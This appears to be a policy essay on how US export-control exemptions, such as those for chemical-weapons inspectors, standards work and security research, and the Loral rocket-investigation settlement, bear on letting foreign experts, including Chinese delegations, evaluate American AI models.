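The hardest problem is that the precautions make the visit less useful. Recorded answers and charts are safer to show than live answers and raw activations, but a suspicious visitor will trust them less. If the laboratory controls everything he sees, he can report little more than what it chose to show him. A useful visit has to let him choose at least some of the tests and watch them run. This is easiest to allow on subjects where a surprising answer can't help anyone build a weapon.

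## Have inspectors and joint technical work been exempted before?

Yes, US export rules already make allowances for chemical-weapons inspectors, engineers who write technical standards, and people who report software flaws. Nobody wrote these allowances for AI evaluation, but the one for standards could cover some joint safety work, even with researchers from listed Chinese companies. The aftermath of a 1996 rocket crash shows the risk of experts from two rival countries working together without an exemption or a license.

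### The Long March investigation

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over as it left the launch pad and hit a hillside 22 seconds into its flight. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launch, blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance unit. After three such failures in 38 months, insurers wanted outside experts to check that finding before they covered more launches.

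China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, the satellite maker Hughes, and several other aerospace companies. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and then in Beijing. Loral knew from the start that it had licenses for launching the satellite but none for investigating a failed launch. At the first meeting, its export-control manager told the reviewers that they could ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss anything in the public domain.

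The advice about the public domain was wrong because the ITAR's rule on defense services applies even to help based on public information. An experienced rocket engineer who uses an encyclopedia article to steer a technical discussion with a foreign engineer may be performing a defense service, although just handing over the article is not one.

The reviewers' report, about 200 pages long, suggested two other places where the fault might lie and recommended tests to check them. Loral sent it to China Great Wall in May without showing it to any US agency. Chinese engineers ran tests, dropped their original explanation and traced the fault to one of those two places. A Pentagon export analyst learned of the review only when he read about it in a trade newspaper.

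US agencies disagreed about the harm. The CIA, which looked only at missile proliferation, had no concerns. The Defense Department thought the reviewers had very likely led China to the true cause and that their help would probably make Chinese missiles more reliable. A later interagency team worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose a failure and could use the same methods on missiles.

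The State Department accused Loral of breaking the terms of its licenses and exporting defense services without permission. Loral had said its employees acted in good faith and did minimal harm, and it denied that the review led to any of China's improvements. The *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc* settled the case in January 2002. Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges but accepted a $20 million penalty, of which it could spend $6 million on better compliance. It also accepted the ITAR's rule on public information.

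Hughes concluded in 1996 that its employees had made no unauthorized export. The employees had reportedly told Loral to get the State Department's approval before giving China documents. The State Department (2003) nonetheless brought 123 charges against Hughes and against Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. The charges also covered a failed launch in 1995 and data about other satellites. When a reporter pointed out that insurers had asked for the investigations, the department's spokesman replied that the companies still had to follow their license conditions.

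Hughes and Boeing settled in March 2003 for $32 million, the State Department announced. They paid $20 million in cash, and the rest went toward compliance, including money they had already spent on it. Hughes paid $15 million of the cash and Boeing $5 million, according to Via Satellite's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003).

In AI, the closest parallel would be an American evaluator who works out why a Chinese military model fails and suggests how to fix it. The same help with an ordinary civilian model would be much safer legally, because the EAR mostly don't control services. But the case suggests that a review can do harm even when the Americans only examine the other side's data, because the reviewers conveyed a great deal through their questions and suggestions.

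### Inspectors

License Exception GOV is the part of the EAR that covers governments and international inspectors (eCFR, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Its most generous terms apply to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries keep their promise not to make chemical weapons.

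OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, including American ones, and need to look at the equipment and ask how it works. GOV therefore lets a company release controlled technology about the inspected site to them, whether by showing them equipment or by talking to them. It also covers technology for training inspectors and lets inspectors use abroad what they learned in the United States.

This part of GOV depends on a person's role rather than their nationality. It covers "foreign nationals of the inspection team" and doesn't exclude Chinese inspectors. Its main nationality restriction is on access to certain upgraded computers, and applies only to nationals of a few countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism.

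The exception also doesn't let inspectors take samples collected in the United States out of the country, and it covers some military items only when they go to close allies. It applies only if the inspected company's business information stays confidential.

The exemption for nuclear inspectors is narrower. GOV lets companies send equipment and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The inspectors may take these items to any country if they keep control of them and return them afterwards. But the provision doesn't mention technology, so it wouldn't cover an engineer explaining a controlled design to a visiting inspector. It also excludes the most sensitive items and some encryption.

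Both allowances exist because the inspections, like export controls, are meant to keep dangerous materials out of weapons. Requiring a license for every conversation at a chemical plant would make the inspections very difficult.

### Standards work with listed companies

A technical standard is a shared set of rules, such as those that let one company's phone work on another company's network. Engineers from competing firms write most standards together, and the Chinese telecom company Huawei takes part. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers needed a license to share even EAR99 technology with it.

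BIS needed three rules to fix this problem. Within a week of the listing, it issued a temporary license for work on 5G mobile standards. In June 2020 it replaced the license with a rule that let companies share some low-level technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates in standards organizations. But other listed companies attended the same meetings, so American firms stopped sharing information there. Some standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

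In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to all organizations listed under the Entity List's main provision. This still left out military users and more than 400 organizations that BIS had listed under other provisions since the 2020 rule. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organization might attend. So in July 2024 BIS stopped basing the permission on who was taking part and made qualifying information no longer subject to the EAR.

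The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) argued that losing American influence over standards was a far greater security risk than sharing low-level technology with listed companies. Commenters had also warned that companies shut out of standards meetings might not disclose security flaws they found.

The exclusion covers technology or software that is EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in certain encryption categories. The release must be for work on a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. A standard can count as published even if readers have to pay for it or join an organization, as long as anyone interested can do so.

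The work can include writing, revising, interpreting or applying a standard, and checking whether a product meets it. The exclusion doesn't cover most attack tools, know-how for dangerous pathogens or anything under the ITAR. BIS also declined to exempt everything a standards body does, so the exclusion doesn't cover a side conversation about a company's next product.

This is probably the most useful existing allowance for AI evaluation, because most unpublished testing methods are EAR99. Suppose the company researcher from the previous section, whose employer is on the Entity List, comes to California to help write a public standard for testing whether models resist shutdown. The laboratory could explain its unpublished test methods to him and show him the code needed for the standard without a license.

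On a broader reading, the laboratory could also run the published test on its own model with him and discuss the results, since that would be applying the standard. That reading is plausible but untested. Giving him the model's weights or explaining how the laboratory trained it would be much harder to justify, because a standard for testing shutdown doesn't require either. The laboratory would still have to consider the separate limits on Americans' help with weapons and military intelligence, which can apply to information outside the EAR.

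### Security flaws and attack tools

Security researchers won exemptions from export controls after a long argument over spyware. During the Arab Spring, activists discovered that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control tools that work with "intrusion software", along with the know-how for developing it.

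But people who defend computers use much of the same know-how. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes the reaction when BIS proposed an American version of the controls in 2015. Under the proposal, a researcher might have needed a license to send a foreign colleague an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. BIS withdrew the proposal.

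The United States then tried to change the international list. It failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017, with security experts advising its delegation. By then, according to a participant's account in The Hill, every other member had adopted the original controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the changes into the EAR in an October 2021 rule, which took effect the following January. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2022) revised them that May.

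One change removed know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the intrusion-software entry. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021) quotes the definition of vulnerability disclosure, which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing the flaw with them, to resolve it. Incident response covers exchanging information needed to deal with an attack.

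Suppose an American laboratory's model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software. The laboratory can explain to the company how an attacker would exploit the flaw without a license under the intrusion-software entry. The exclusion that allows this doesn't cover the source code of attack tools. Unpublished know-how also remains subject to the EAR even when it falls outside that entry, so the laboratory may still need a license if the company is on the Entity List.

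BIS created a second allowance, License Exception ACE, which does cover the tools. It applies to deemed exports, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. ACE normally bars private users in China, but according to JD Supra, this bar doesn't apply to deemed exports, vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A researcher from an unlisted private Chinese company could therefore read an attack tool's source code in California without a license. He generally couldn't take a copy home unless he needed it to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.

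Researchers who work for the Chinese government are in a much worse position because ACE doesn't cover deemed exports to government users from China (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule also has provisions for organizations that a government partly owns or controls, so a laboratory should check these before relying on ACE for a professor at a state university. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions on government users apply even when the purpose is to disclose a flaw. The separate exclusion for know-how still allows a government agency that has to repair its own software to be told how an attack on it would work.

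### What would carry over to AI evaluation?

The chemical inspectors' exemption is the most appealing model because it lets people from rival states look at sensitive equipment and ask questions about it, but itrests on a treaty and an inspection organization that AI lacks. Because OPCW inspectors work for that organization, a company knows who they are and what they are allowed to check. A visiting Chinese AI delegation would report to its own government or employer. If BIS simply exempted "AI inspectors", it would be unclear who qualified.

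AI tests can also reveal more than an inspector needs to learn. An evaluator who asks a model for a weapon design may receive a workable one, whereas a chemical inspector can check whether a plant makes a banned substance without learning a better way to make it. Any exemption for AI evaluation would therefore have to limit what evaluators see, as the standards exclusion does, and not just require a good purpose.

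The cybersecurity rules usefully limit the audience by allowing disclosure to whoever can fix the problem. But the laboratory is usually the one that can fix a flaw in its own model. A foreign visitor who finds a way around the model's safeguards can report it without the laboratory exporting anything. If the laboratory then explains to the visitor why they failed, the existing definition doesn't clearly cover that explanation, because the visitor isn't responsible for repairing the safeguards. The argument for an exemption would be stronger if the visitor's employer had the same flaw in its own model and needed the explanation to fix it.

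The table shows what the existing allowances might do for a Chinese visitor in California.

| What the laboratory wants to share | Standards exclusion | Cybersecurity allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished methods for testing deception | Covers them if they are for a standard meant for publication | Not relevant |
| Source code of attack tools | Usually no help | ACE may cover it if the visitor is outside government and his employer is unlisted |
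| How an attacker would exploit a flaw in the visitor's own product | Usually no help | The know-how exclusion applies, but the Entity List may still require a license |
| Know-how for making a dangerous pathogen | No help | No help |
| A copy of a model's weights | Hard to justify | Not relevant |

### Which route could a visit use?

An individual license is the only route designed for one laboratory that wants to share controlled technology with particular people, but it takes months and is hard to use for a short visit. It works better for evaluators who return regularly. Bloomfield and colleagues note that BIS and the State Department can both authorize repeated transfers to named foreign parties over several years. A British testing team could use such a license for successive models, but a Chinese team would still face the restrictive licensing policies for China.

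A published license exception would be easier for laboratories, since any company that met its conditions could use it without applying for a license. BIS could write one fairly quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to seek public comments first. In earlier cases, though, BIS took five years to settle the rules on standards, and security researchers waited about eight years for their allowances. An exception in the EAR also wouldn't change the State Department's rules on military data or the Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology.

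A visit arranged between governments could use another part of GOV, which lets a US agency share items while carrying out a program with a foreign government if the law authorizes the program and the president can control it. The military, police and intelligence services of a few embargoed countries can't use this part, but China isn't one of those countries. A US agency that tests AI models could therefore, in principle, run a joint test with a Chinese government institute.

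The agency would need a real program, because it can't use GOV to pass on a company's material merely as a convenience. If the laboratory shares the material itself, it needs a contract with the agency and a written authorization that specifies the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners. This version of GOV excludes anything controlled to prevent the spread of chemical or biological weapons, so it couldn't cover the most sensitive biological tests. If the Chinese institute were on the Entity List, license exceptions would normally be unavailable.

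Bloomfield and colleagues are more hopeful about using GOV for biological tests. They describe it as covering foreign ministries and agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense. GOV may cover transfers to them when a US agency makes the transfer itself, because the exclusion for biological items appears only in the paragraph about companies.

GOV has a separate paragraph for allied governments, but that paragraph mainly covers items for official use in allied territory and excludes cybersecurity items. It is therefore a poor fit for a hacking test in California.

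Commerce could also exempt particular organizations by name, as it did in the June 26 letter to Anthropic. Such an exemption is quick, and Commerce could limit it to one institute, one model and one week. But in June Commerce was lifting a requirement it had imposed two weeks earlier, whereas an exemption from the control list would probably take a license or a new rule. Officials would also have to defend naming a Chinese institute, which few would want to do.

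The remaining option is to design the test so that nobody releases anything controlled. This needs no permission and is the most realistic choice for a Chinese delegation coming in the next few months. The laboratory could combine it with the standards exclusion, for example by using the visit to develop a public test for deception.

The Loral case suggests how to run such a visit. The reviewers in Palo Alto got a short briefing on what they could say, but no government monitor attended, though a license would almost certainly have required one. The settlement required Loral to set up a computer system to ensure that the government reviewed documents before release whenever a license called for it, and to keep an archive of what it released. A laboratory could take similar precautions on a smaller scale by giving one person the authority to stop a conversation and having that person check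 every page a visitor takes home.

### Proposals for evaluators

Bloomfield and colleagues made the most detailed proposal in December 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization for weapons-risk testing. They want BIS and the State Department to confirm that good-faith biological tests serve national security, and to promise to answer evaluators' license applications within a fixed time. The proposal would then add a license exception to the EAR and a matching exemption to the ITAR.

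Only approved organizations could use these exemptions. They might have to screen their staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records for the government and submit to audits. The foreign evaluators would come from countries that the government considers low-risk. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests too, because laboratories usually run them at the same time.

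One objection, which they raise themselves, is that strict controls can encourage testing. A company may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, so it has good reason to check for this before release. An exemption could preserve that incentive by covering the tests but not the public release.

A more serious objection is that an evaluator might remember or misuse a dangerous answer. Screening and audits reduce that risk but can't remove it. Limiting the proposal to low-risk countries makes it easier to defend, but would almost certainly exclude Chinese evaluators. The proposal would let the British biologist read her own team's test results, but it wouldn't give rival states a way to check each other's models.

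*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new federal agency that would review advanced models for 30 days before release and accredit outside evaluators. Accreditation wouldn't be an export exemption, but it could provide the official way to decide who counts as an evaluator that an exemption would need. Rasser wants the United States and its allies to recognize each other's security evaluations first, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls much later. He would start with an existing network of ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

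Critics say industry might capture such an agency or politicians might misuse it. Rasser replies that the June order already showed the danger of capture, because it followed a private report from one company about another's model. He proposes giving the agency's leaders fixed terms, publishing its unclassified findings and accrediting several competing evaluators.

Funding is another difficulty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

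Rasser admits that allies are already trying to depend less on the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. In September the White House asked developers to withhold models from British testers, which must have made allies warier. Mutual recognition might also mean fewer foreign experts visit American laboratories, since it is meant to let one country rely on another's tests instead of repeating them.
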